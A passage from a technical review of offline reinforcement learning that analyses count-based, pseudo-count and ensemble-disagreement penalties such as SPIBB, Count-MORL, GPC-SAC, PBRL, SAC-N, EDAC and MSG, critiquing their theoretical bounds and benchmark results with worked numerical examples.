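$V$ is the expected return and $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. $\hat{C}$ is an allowance for model error, between 0 and 1, that shrinks with the square root of the count. The formula averages $\hat{C}$ over the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits in the learned model. $\epsilon$ is the largest error in $\hat{C}$, over all pairs, caused by a wrong count.

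Kim and Oh take $\pi$ to be the behaviour policy and conclude that the learned policy will do at least as well, because the data cover the behaviour policy's own actions. This conclusion is too strong because the slack in the bound is so large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the bracket is 19,800 times $R_{max}$, while the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200 times $R_{max}$, so the theorem is informative only if the bracket is below about 0.01. Even with perfect counts and 95 per cent confidence, that takes roughly 60,000 records of a typical pair. And because $\epsilon$ is a maximum, a single unseen pair with a high pseudo-count makes the bound useless.

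The theory also requires a penalty of 99 times $R_{max}$ times $\hat{C}$. In the experiments, Kim and Oh chose $\beta$ from 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, tuning the penalty by hand as Laroche and colleagues did for RaMDP.

The Count-MORL experiments used 12 datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. Three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, have four datasets each, collected from a random policy, a partly trained policy, that policy's training history, and a mixture of partly trained and expert policies. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The comparison covered five model-based algorithms, two model-free ones and behavioural cloning, with five random seeds for Count-MORL.

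Count-MORL had the best score or came close to it on 10 of the 12 datasets. On Hopper data from the partly trained policy, it scored 103.6, compared with 95.4 for MOReL and 20.9 for MOPO. MOReL was clearly better on the random data for Hopper (53.6 against 30.7) and Walker2d (37.3 against 21.9).

The comparison with MOPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the count, because Count-MORL takes most of its settings from MOPO and changes the penalty. But Kim and Oh also allowed longer simulations than MOPO's usual 2 or 5 steps, and they noted that simulation length matters a great deal, so the count may not explain all of the improvement. They also checked the hash counts on grids of 64 squares, where the counts matched the true ones. Those grids are a finite problem in which states repeat, so the check doesn't show how the hash codes group a robot's states.

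Other model-based work estimates the error in different ways. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise inconsistency in the Bellman estimates from learned models and report better results than earlier methods on most D4RL tasks. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) penalises unfamiliar state-action pairs. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) aims to avoid such a penalty.

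### The dispute over random network distillation

A penalty can also be computed directly from a prediction error, without converting the error into a count. Rezaeifar and colleagues introduced this approach in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021). Their algorithm, TD3-CVAE, trains a network to reconstruct the recorded actions from a compressed code and penalises actions that the network reconstructs badly.

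Random network distillation is a simpler source of prediction errors, but Rezaeifar and colleagues found that it did not separate recorded actions from unfamiliar ones well enough for offline use. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues argued in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) that the errors do separate the two, and that the difficulty is in training the policy to reduce those errors.

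With continuous actions, a separate network, the actor, chooses the action. It learns by shifting its output in the direction that raises the estimated value minus the penalty. The penalty must therefore be high on unfamiliar actions and also fall steadily towards familiar ones, or the actor cannot find them. Nikulin and colleagues found that a naive way of combining the state and action in the random target network prevented the actor from reducing the penalty effectively. They switched to feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which one input rescales and shifts the features that the network computes from the other. The resulting algorithm, SAC-RND, performed about as well as methods that train large ensembles of networks.

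Chen, Liu and colleagues later collected scores that fit this reply. SAC-RND averages 75.4 over the 12 D4RL datasets described above, and TD3-CVAE averages 50.3. But the two algorithms differ in more than their penalty, so the gap does not measure the effect of FiLM alone.

The reply also matters less for SPIBB than for penalty methods. SPIBB compares the count of each listed action with a threshold, so it doesn't use the count's slope. The counts for one record and a hundred records must still differ, though, and random network distillation may give similar counts for both after long training.

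### Counts on a grid and in a codebook

Shen and Huang (2024), in *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went back to explicit counts. Their algorithm, GPC-SAC, divides each dimension of the actions into equal intervals and counts visits to the resulting cells. It adds a penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Recorded transitions keep their ordinary targets. For an action that the current policy picks in a recorded state, the target is

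$$\max\left(0,\; Q(x,a) - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{\tilde{N}(x,a)}}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of training rounds so far. A tenth of the penalty applies to the policy's actions in the next state.

The floor at zero is meant to stabilise early training, but it assumes that returns are positive. On the helicopter task, crashing earns −1. If the network correctly estimated an action's value at −1, this target would pull the estimate up to 0, and the pull would be stronger the more often the policy chose that action.

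A larger problem is that the counts seem to grow without new data. Shen and Huang say the penalty shrinks during training until the policy becomes likely to choose promising actions outside the dataset. Their proof that the policy keeps improving also assumes that counts never fall from one round to the next. With a fixed count, the penalty would rise with $T$, so it can only shrink if the counter includes the policy's own choices during training. If an action has no records and the counter adds one visit per round, the penalty falls from $0.48\alpha$ at round 10 to $0.08\alpha$ at round 1,000, although nobody has tried the action in the real environment.

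This departs from the purpose of a count in SPIBB, which is to reflect epistemic uncertainty. That uncertainty shrinks only with more data, and evaluating an action a thousand times during training adds no information about its outcome.

Grids also become unwieldy as dimensions are added. For Hopper, which has three action dimensions, Shen and Huang used 15 or 25 intervals per dimension. Fifteen intervals give 3,375 cells for Hopper but would give more than 11 million for HalfCheetah, which has six action dimensions, so they used 5 to 7 there. For simulated hands with 24 to 28 action dimensions, they used one, which leaves the grid very little resolution.

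Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the grid with groups that a network learns from the data. The network turns a state-action pair into 64 numbers, splits them into four parts, and replaces each part with the nearest of 256 vectors in a codebook. The labels of the four chosen vectors identify the group, and the program counts how often each sequence of labels occurs. A clustering step during training keeps all the vectors in use; without it, about 40 per cent went unused.

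The rest of the algorithm closely follows GPC-SAC, with a penalty of $\beta \ln t/\sqrt{\tilde{N}(x,a)}$ at training step $t$. Chen and colleagues state that the counts increase during training, so the penalty can fade here too.

Both groups used five seeds and 15 D4RL datasets, the 12 above plus one per robot collected with an expert policy. Shen and Huang compared GPC-SAC with TD3-CVAE and four other model-free methods. Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with GPC-SAC, TD3-CVAE, SAC-RND and four others. The table shows each algorithm's average published score on the 12 datasets common to all of them. It includes PBRL, which penalises disagreement among ten networks, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of the policy's preferred actions relative to those of recorded actions.

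| Algorithm | Basis of the penalty | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3-CVAE | reconstruction error | 50.3 |
| CQL | no explicit uncertainty estimate | 56.2 |
| PBRL | disagreement among networks | 66.1 |
| GPC-SAC | grid count | 70.9 |
| SAC-RND | prediction error | 75.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | codebook count | 75.9 |

The TD3-CVAE average uses the score of 46.7 that Chen and colleagues report for Hopper's training-history data. Shen and Huang list 100.6 for that dataset, but the average in their table is consistent with a score of 46.7.

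The 2026 codebook method therefore performs about as well as a prediction-error method from 2023. Chen and colleagues call the two comparable, and the codebook method's scores varied widely on two of the Hopper datasets, with standard deviations of 12 and 19. Its clearest gains over GPC-SAC were on two navigation tasks in larger mazes, where it scored 179.2 and 231.7 against 103.7 and 134.3. It scored higher on two of the three simulated-hand tasks but had the lower average across all three, 102.9 against 105.1.

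Counting is cheap compared with training an ensemble. GPC-SAC took 47.7 seconds per training round, plain SAC 42.1 and PBRL 178.9.

Neither study measures how much the count itself contributes. Shen and Huang varied the grid, the learning rates and the strength of the penalty, but never replaced the count with something else. Chen and colleagues found that training failed on the expert HalfCheetah data with only one or two codebooks, or without the clustering step, so their algorithm depends on fairly fine groups. They did not test whether a constant penalty on every action the policy chooses would work as well as their count. Their accuracy test used grids whose states were already discrete, so it checked the program that stores the counts but not the network that forms the groups.

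### Choosing the confidence level later

A penalty method fixes its degree of pessimism before training. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one network to estimate values at every degree. Its output $Q(x,a,\delta)$ should be a lower bound on the action's true best value with probability at least $1-\delta$. A small $\delta$ gives a cautious estimate. In a finite problem, the training target for a recorded transition is

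$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a',\delta) \;-\; \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\max(1, N_\mathcal{D}(x,a))}}$$

The published formula also searches over smaller values of $\delta$, but the target rises with $\delta$, so the search always ends at $\delta$ itself.

For a single state, changing $\delta$ amounts to changing the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 4$, the penalty coefficient is 3.3 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 8.6 at $\delta = 0.01$. In the four-action example, the agent takes the rare $a_3$ when $\delta$ is above about 0.05 and the well-sampled $a_1$ when it is below. The agent adjusts $\delta$ as it acts, favoring levels whose value estimates fit the rewards and states observed so far.

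The Atari version counts only states. Hong and colleagues tried to estimate state-action counts from the features in the network's last layer, but the estimates did not reliably distinguish recorded actions from unrecorded ones in the same state. State counts worked better, so they used the CQL rule to lower the values of unfamiliar actions and adjusted the strength of this penalty according to the state count. At the junction where the vehicle always braked, the high state count would also weaken the pessimism about accelerating.

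The tests covered 17 Atari games with five seeds. The datasets were random samples of 1 and 5 per cent of a DQN agent's recorded training, and the first 10 per cent of it, when the agent was still playing badly. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the original DQN 100. REM is an earlier offline method that trains on random mixtures of several value estimates. "Fixed level" keeps the state counts and trains at all confidence levels, but plays at only one. "Adaptive ensemble" switches between separately trained networks and has no confidence levels.

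| Data | REM | CQL | Adaptive ensemble | Fixed level | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 16.5 | 56.9 | 15.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% sample | 60.2 | 105.7 | 57.2 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% | 73.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

The fixed-level version is the closest any of these studies comes to an ablation of the count, and its result is not encouraging. It differs from CQL mainly in using state counts and training at many levels, yet it scores nearly the same on all three datasets. The full method's gain therefore comes from adjusting the level during play. That gain is clear only on the first 10 per cent of the data, where REM and the adaptive ensemble come close to the full method. On the 1 per cent sample, the full method's 95 per cent confidence interval overlaps heavily with CQL's.

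Adjusting the level also requires experience with the new policy, which safe policy improvement assumes is unavailable or risky to collect. An Atari agent can play a few poor games while it finds the right level, but a hospital or network operator would bear the consequences of those early decisions.

### Penalised policies can do worse than the data

None of these studies reports how often the new policy beats the behaviour policy. Each D4RL setting has one fixed dataset, and the seeds vary only the training. The experiments therefore do not measure the risk of drawing an unlucky dataset, which SPIBB's tests did measure. Even if each seed used a new dataset, five would be too few to estimate a 10%-CVaR.

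Kim and Oh's results include behavioural cloning, a rough stand-in for the baseline. On Walker2d data from a partly trained policy, the clone scored 6.6, MOPO −0.1 and Count-MORL 87.6. On the matching Hopper data, the clone scored 29.0, MOPO 20.9 and Count-MORL 103.6. MOPO also penalises uncertain predictions but scored below the clone on both datasets, so a penalty alone does not keep a policy above the level of its data.

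## Can disagreement between networks replace a count?

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their Q-values for an action should be close together when there is plenty of data on it and spread apart when there is little. Ensemble disagreement could therefore replace the count in SPIBB without requiring a distance between states, a density model or a hash code. Several algorithms based on it score highly on the D4RL benchmark. However, disagreement within their ensembles mostly separates recorded actions from unrecorded ones, and is much less reliable at separating an action with one record from an action with a hundred.

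### From variance to an effective count

Suppose the outcomes of an action have variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ independent outcomes then has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If the variance $v$ across the ensemble matched the variance of that average, the count would follow from it:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{v}$$

The same ensemble variance can correspond to very different amounts of data, depending on $\sigma^2$. A variance of 0.5 corresponds to 8 records if $\sigma^2 = 4$, but only 0.08 of a record if $\sigma^2 = 0.04$.

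The noise level is usually unknown, and it differs between actions. Estimating it requires several outcomes of the same action in the same state, and in a continuous problem the dataset rarely contains even two. Coin-flip counting avoids this difficulty because the program generates the noise itself, with a known variance of 1.

The uncertainty in a Q-value also includes uncertainty about later states. Suppose an action has 1,000 records and always leads to the same poorly explored state, where the networks' values have a standard deviation of 2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, their values for the action have a standard deviation of 1.8 and a variance of 3.24. With $\sigma^2 = 4$, the effective count is 1.2. SPIBB would use the true count of 1,000 for this action and handle the poorly explored state separately.

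### How to make networks differ

The simplest design is a deep ensemble, in which the networks share an architecture and a dataset and differ only in their initial weights. Another design gives each network its own resampled copy of the dataset, which is bootstrapping in the statistical sense. A third adds a random prior to each network.

The arithmetic is easiest for tabular Q-values and a single state-action pair. Let $\sigma^2 = 4$, and let each resampling member draw $n$ outcomes with replacement from the $n$ recorded ones. The table gives the expected variance across a large ensemble after training.

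| Records | Variance needed, $\sigma^2/n$ | Different initial values | Resampled data | Count implied by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 101 |

Ensemble members that differ only in their initial values all converge to the same average for any pair with records, so they disagree only about pairs with none. Resampling each pair's records works well with 100 records but fails with one, because every draw returns the same outcome. Pairs with one record misled Basic RL on the grid, and the members of either ensemble would agree with each other on a single lucky outcome. If each member resamples the whole dataset instead, about 37 per cent of them miss a pair's only record and keep their initial values for that pair. The members then disagree somewhat, but by an amount that depends on those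 initial values and not on the noise.

A random prior is a fixed, untrained network whose output each member adds to its own. Training cancels the prior where there are data and leaves it in place elsewhere. To get close to the right variance, the program must also prevent training from cancelling the prior completely and add separate random noise to each member's targets. With a suitable prior, the variance is then $\sigma^2/(n+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. But the added noise must have variance $\sigma^2$, so the method still requires the value of $\sigma^2$.

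These cases are less distinct with neural networks, because the networks share weights between states and rarely fit every target exactly. The table shows what happens when they fit the data well.

### Copying the baseline where networks disagree

A disagreement threshold $\tau$ could define SPIBB's bootstrapped set directly:

$$\mathfrak{B} = \{(x,a) : v(x,a) > \tau\}$$

If the noise is known and the same everywhere, a variance threshold of $\tau = \sigma^2/N_\wedge$ reproduces the count rule. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $N_\wedge = 8$, the policy would copy the baseline wherever the variance exceeds 0.5.

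If the noise varies, a fixed $\tau$ has an advantage over a fixed count. Five records may be enough for an action whose outcome barely changes, while a hundred may be too few for one whose reward is either 100 or 0. A variance threshold would require more data in the second case, if the ensemble's variance reflects the noise.

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, use an ensemble for a related decision, whether to imitate a demonstrated action. They build on the Q-filter, which imitates the demonstration only if its estimated value is higher than that of the policy's own action. They also list three online methods (Active DQN, RCMP and CHAT) that use uncertainty to make a yes-or-no decision about demonstrations. Their own method, SPReD, replaces the yes or no with a probability:

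$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{Q}_d - \bar{Q}_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\pi^2}}\right)$$

$\bar{Q}_d$ and $\bar{Q}_\pi$ are the ensemble's mean values for the demonstrated action and the policy's action, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability sets how strongly the policy imitates the demonstrated action during training. On a block-stacking task, SPReD reached a success rate of 0.920, compared with 0.064 for an existing method.

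SPReD is less cautious than SPIBB when value estimates are uncertain. Suppose the policy's action has a mean value of 2 and the demonstrated action has a mean of 1. With standard deviations of 0.1, $p$ is practically zero. With standard deviations of 2, $p$ rises to 0.36, and it stays below one half however much the networks disagree, as long as the policy's action has the higher mean. SPIBB would copy the baseline's probability for the uncertain action in full. SPReD can be less cautious because its agent keeps interacting with the environment and can correct a bad choice.

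### Learning less from uncertain targets

Offline algorithms more often use disagreement to change how the Q-values are learned. In *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) modify BEAR, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Their algorithm, UWAC, reduces the influence of uncertain targets by multiplying each transition's training error by $\beta/\text{Var}[Q(x',a')]$. It multiplies the policy update by a similar factor.

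The variance comes from dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Running the same input 100 times with different selections gives 100 estimates. Wu and colleagues write the total variance as the noise in the data plus the spread of these estimates, and use only the spread. The spread is the right term for epistemic uncertainty, but it cannot be converted into a count without the noise term. At a fixed dropout rate, it also may not shrink to zero as data accumulate, because units are still switched off at random.

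Giving an error less weight differs from lowering the value estimate directly. With a table of values and a single record, training reaches the same target whether the weight is 1 or 0.01, but at a different speed. In a network that shares parameters between states, however, a low weight reduces the target's influence on other estimates. UWAC also caps the inverse variance at 1.5, so every variance below about 0.67 gets the same weight.

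The scores that Wu and colleagues report on 15 D4RL datasets average 73.7 for UWAC and 53.5 for BEAR. In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) retrained both on newer versions of the datasets and obtained averages of 50.4 and 38.8, so UWAC still scored higher, but by a smaller margin. On a small set of human demonstrations of twirling a pen, UWAC scored 65.0 and BEAR −1.0. Dropout without the weighting did worse than BEAR, so the benefit did not come from dropout alone.

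### Subtracting the disagreement

PBRL, the algorithm that Bai and colleagues introduced, lowers the value instead. Each network $k$ learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\big(Q_k(x',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\, U(x',a')\big)$$

where $U$ is the standard deviation across the ensemble. PBRL also trains on actions that the current policy picks in recorded states, with the target $\max(0,\ Q_k - \beta_{\text{ood}}\, U)$. No recorded outcome enters this second target.

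Bai and colleagues connect $U$ to a count in a linear model. If every state-action pair has its own feature, their penalty becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_\mathcal{D}(x,a)+\lambda}}$$

which is RaMDP's penalty with a constant that keeps it finite for unseen pairs. They describe the penalty as proportional to the reciprocal of the count, but the formula gives the reciprocal of its square root. The connection holds for the linear model and a suitably chosen $\beta$, which has to absorb the noise level.

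With neural networks, disagreement alone was not enough. Bai and colleagues tried PBRL without the extra training on the policy's actions, and with three other ways of controlling the networks away from the data. Only the extra training worked acceptably. The best values of $\beta_{\text{in}}$ lay between 0.0001 and 0.01, so a disagreement of 10 would lower a recorded transition's target by at most about 0.1. Most of the pessimism must therefore come from the second target.

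That target can remove the disagreement that a SPIBB threshold would need. Suppose three networks value an unrecorded action at 1, 2 and 3. These values have a standard deviation of 0.82, and with $\beta_{\text{ood}} = 5$ all three targets fall below zero, so the floor sets each of them to 0. Once the networks have learned these targets, they agree about the action despite having no data on it. This does little harm in PBRL if returns are positive, because the agreed value is low. But a disagreement threshold would treat the action as well sampled, and SPIBB could then take away its baseline probability.

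PBRL averaged 74.4 on the 15 datasets, or 76.7 with random priors, compared with 67.4 for CQL. Performance was reasonable with six or more networks.

### Taking the lowest of many estimates

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that a simpler rule works well. SAC normally trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets. They increased the number of networks to $N$ and called the result SAC-N.

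If the networks' estimates follow a normal distribution, their minimum is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for two networks, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for fifty and 3.0 for five hundred. Going from ten networks to five hundred therefore less than doubles the penalty.

Some tasks needed the full 500 networks. On data from a partly trained policy for the one-legged robot Hopper, ordinary SAC scored 0.8, while SAC-N with $N = 500$ scored 100.3. The Hopper tasks generally needed 200 to 500 networks, while five or fewer were enough for data from a policy's training history.

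An and colleagues attributed the need for so many networks to gradients that point the same way. Suppose three networks agree on the value of a recorded action, and their estimates rise by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for each unit the action moves in one direction. One unit away, their disagreement, measured by standard deviation, is only 0.08, and even the lowest estimate is 1.9 higher than at the recorded action, so the policy moves there with no data to support it. If the slopes were −2, 0 and 2, the lowest estimate would fall by 2 in either direction.

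Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a training term that makes the networks' gradients differ at recorded actions. On the Hopper tasks, EDAC matched SAC-N while using fewer than 50 networks. Over 18 datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2, SAC-N 84.5 and CQL 73.7.

EDAC's disagreement measures distance from recorded actions more than the number of records. All the networks learn the same target for a recorded action, which pulls their estimates together whether the action has one record or a thousand. The added term then creates disagreement around that action, with a strength that the user sets. This suits D4RL's simulated robots, where one record shows what an action does because the physics has no random noise. It is unsuitable for SPIBB's grid and helicopter, where one lucky outcome can make a bad action look good.

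SAC-N also performed poorly on a small dataset. Trained on 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations of the pen task, it scored 9.5, compared with 25.8 for behavioural cloning and 52.1 for EDAC.

### How shared targets can undo pessimism

SAC-N and EDAC train every network on the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this can raise values that it should lower. They analyzed infinitely wide networks, whose training they could describe exactly, with a target equal to the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation.

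Pessimism can produce a bonus when lowering the target for one state-action pair raises a network's estimate for another. Suppose that lowering the target for a recorded pair B by 1 raises the estimate for another pair A by 0.8. Before any disagreement passes between pairs, the networks disagree by 0.5 at A and by 2 at the pair that follows B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pessimism lowers B's target by 1.8, which raises A's estimate by 1.44. The direct penalty at A subtracts only 0.5, so A ends with a net bonus of 0.94.

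With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimates, and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. If the two sources of disagreement are independent, the spread at A is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.44^2} \approx 1.52$, and A gets a penalty of that size. A standard deviation is never negative, so the penalty cannot become a bonus.

To check that the problem occurs outside infinite-width theory, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear models with 25 transitions and 60 input features. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the values might diverge. In 221 of the runs, at least one pair received a bonus.

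Their own algorithm, MSG, gives each network a separate target. They tested it on antmaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the end. In the data, the robot runs along other routes, so the policy has to combine pieces of different journeys. The table includes CQL and IQL. IQL is an offline method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions in its targets.

| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
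|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets differed from MSG by two lines of code and failed completely on these mazes with either 4 or 64 networks. On the simpler robot datasets, the version using the shared minimum performed as well as MSG with 4 networks, but with 64 it got much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets.

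This last result seems to conflict with those for SAC-N, which also trains its networks toward a shared target, the minimum of their estimates, and sometimes does best with hundreds of networks. An and colleagues varied the number of networks between datasets, so their scores do not show that a large ensemble is safe everywhere. Adding networks also makes SAC-N more pessimistic, and too many can make it overly so.

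### When networks agree without evidence

Published checks of disagreement mainly compare random actions with recorded ones, and disagreement is usually higher for the random actions. An and colleagues found a clear gap with ten networks on one dataset, and the gap in the penalty grew with ensemble size. Bai and colleagues found that disagreement rose slightly when they added a little noise to recorded actions and much more when they added a lot. Their networks had received the extra training on unrecorded actions, so this result is not for a plain ensemble.

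On expert data for the two-legged robot Walker2d, Wu and colleagues found that dropout variance distinguished random actions from recorded ones with an AUC of 0.845. This means that a random action has higher variance than a recorded one about 85 per cent of the time. They point out that some random actions resemble recorded ones, so not all of the remaining 15 per cent are mistakes.

A correct ranking does not guarantee correct counts. If every variance were ten times too small, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every effective count would be ten times too high. A threshold of 8 would then admit actions with a single record.

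Narrow data cause a different failure. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need an additional CQL-style penalty on datasets that contain only expert behaviour. They believe an ensemble cannot predict the values of poor actions if its training data contain none. SPIBB is most useful with a competent baseline, which produces this kind of data.

Networks can also all make the same error. In the red-light example, every network may fail to detect the few pixels that distinguish red from green. They would then all assign a high value to driving on at red, and adding more networks of the same design would only make their agreement look more convincing.

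### Cheaper ensembles

Separate networks slow training by an amount that depends heavily on their size and on the program. MSG with 64 networks trained about a ninth as fast as a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs in which the members share most of their weights. The fastest, with one shared body and 64 output heads, ran at 88 per cent of the single network's speed. All three designs were competitive on the simple robot tasks, but they failed on antmaze with most settings.

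Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a shared weight matrix $W$ in each layer and give each member two vectors, $v_k$ and $s_k$:

$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate matrices hold 655,360 weights, while one shared matrix and ten pairs of vectors hold 70,656.

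The next table gives average scores on the same 15 D4RL datasets. The UWAC, CQL and PBRL scores come from Bai and colleagues. Training times are for Hopper data from a partly trained policy, relative to CQL on the same machine.

| Algorithm | Networks or members | Mean score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWAC | 2, with dropout | 50.4 | not reported |
| CQL | no uncertainty ensemble | 67.4 | 1 |
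| PBRL | 10 | 74.4 | 3.2 |
| EDAC, fixed size | 10 | 71.2 | not reported |
| SAC-N | up to 500 | 82.5 | 1.15 |
| EDAC, size tuned | under 50 | 82.9 | 0.81 |
| Rank-one ensemble | 2 to 20, shared weights | 83.6 | 0.55 |

The lead over PBRL that Nguyen and colleagues emphasise compares their own runs of 3 million steps with PBRL scores from runs of 1 million. Tuned EDAC is a fairer comparison, and the rank-one ensemble scores almost the same as it in less time. SAC-N's 500 networks took much less time than PBRL's ten, because a graphics card can process many small networks in parallel and SAC-N skips the extra training on unrecorded actions.

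The rank-one ensemble is also sensitive to its size. On mixed data for Walker2d, it scored 0.19 with two members, 92.9 with five, 112.8 with ten, 23 with fifteen and 0.4 with twenty. With two members, the estimated values rose to about 300 billion, and with twenty they fell to about −2 trillion. A user would need to find the narrow range that works, and these scores came from evaluation in the simulator. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the ensemble on mazes. One of the designs that proved unreliable on antmaze uses the same shared matrix and paired vectors, so the good scores on robot tasks do not show whether lightweight ensembles can handle harder data.

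### Sampling from the ensemble

An algorithm can also draw predictions from an ensemble without penalising their spread. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains several models of the environment and selects one at random to generate each simulated transition. Its algorithm, PSPO, starts with equal probabilities, then multiplies each model's probability by $e^{-\beta F}$. The score $F$ is the average squared difference between the current Q-values and the Bellman targets the model produces. Lin and colleagues report that PSPO outperforms existing methods on deterministic and noisy benchmarks.

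The score favours models that agree with the current Q-values, which may be wrong. Suppose the Q-network values an action at 5 when it is worth 3. An accurate model produces a target of 3 and gets a score of 4, while an optimistic model produces a target of 5 and gets a score of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimistic model gets 98 per cent of the probability, and its simulated transitions support the overestimate.

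PSPO limits this risk by penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which could be the baseline. But the penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it is the same for moving towards an action recorded once as for moving towards an equally likely action recorded a thousand times.

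## What is lost when counts become estimates?

The improvement theorem for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB covers finite problems with exact counts. Most steps of its proof fail for SPIBB-DQN, which uses pseudo-counts and a neural network. But even in finite problems, the theorem guarantees nothing useful at the thresholds people use, because the loss it allows exceeds the largest possible loss. Losing exact counts is more serious than losing the theorem, because copying the baseline on rare state-action pairs worked well in tests without a useful guarantee but relied on the counts being right.

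### How the proof works

The proof by Laroche and colleagues groups each well-sampled action with any rare actions that follow it. Suppose the agent takes a well-sampled action and reaches a state where the baseline gives rare actions a total probability of 0.3. With probability 0.7, the new policy picks a well-sampled action, which starts a new group. With probability 0.3, it copies one of the baseline's rare actions, and the current group continues until the policy next picks a well-sampled action. The baseline and the new policy use the same groups and differ only in how often they choose each one.

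Every group starts from a pair with at least $N_\wedge$ records. The slack then follows in three steps:

1. A concentration bound limits how far an average of random outcomes is likely to be from its true mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it puts the estimated outcome of every group within $\epsilon = \sqrt{2L/N_\wedge}$ of the truth, where $L$ is the logarithmic term in the theorem.
2. The value of any fixed policy built from these groups is then wrong by at most $2\epsilon V_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ in the fitted model.
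3. This error can affect both the new policy and the baseline, so the comparison between them can be wrong by $4\epsilon V_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the first term of $\zeta$.

The argument holds even when estimates for rare actions are bad, because the baseline takes those actions about as rarely as they appear in the data. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to a state where the baseline takes action $r$ 1 per cent of the time. The action gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal chance, and it appears in the data once, with a reward of +10. The estimate for $r$ is wrong by 10, but its weight in the state's value is 0.01, so that value is wrong by 0.1. This is no more than the ordinary sampling error from averaging over 100 visits.

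### Finite states and repeated outcomes

The concentration bound measures error as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of every next state. This sum cannot exceed 2, and in a finite problem it shrinks towards zero as records accumulate.

On the helicopter task, the L1 distance between the true and estimated next-state distributions stays at 2, however many records are collected from the same state. The noise is continuous, so any exact next state has a true probability of zero, while the fitted model puts all its probability on the next states in the data. A better way of counting visits cannot repair this step of the proof, so a proof for continuous states has to measure error differently.

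The bound also assumes that the records of a pair are independent draws from one distribution. A pseudo-count includes records of other pairs, whose outcomes may follow different distributions. The average of all these records converges to a blend of several pairs' outcomes, and more data only makes the estimate of that blend more precise.

The distance-based kernel is conservative about random noise. A hundred records with a similarity of 0.2 give a pseudo-count of 20, but a plain average of their outcomes has as little noise as an average of a hundred repeat visits. The danger is the systematic difference between neighbouring state-action pairs, because the theorem has no term for it.

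Pooling keeps the proof valid when we know that the state-action pairs share a distribution. Engelen and colleagues give the example of a slippery grid, where the probability of slipping is the same on many squares. Their algorithm adds up the counts of all pairs with matching transition probabilities. The proof is unchanged because the pooled records are repetitions of the same random experiment. A pseudo-count also pools records, but it relies on an assumption that the pairs are similar.

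Nadjahi and colleagues remark that their soft-constraint theorems hold for any error function that, with probability $1-\delta$, bounds the error for every state-action pair at once. The second step of the SPIBB proof likewise needs only a valid bound on the error, whatever its source. This suggests that a pseudo-count need not equal the true count, as long as the error bound computed from it is valid. A pseudo-count that is too low would still meet this condition, because it overstates the error, but one that is too high may not.

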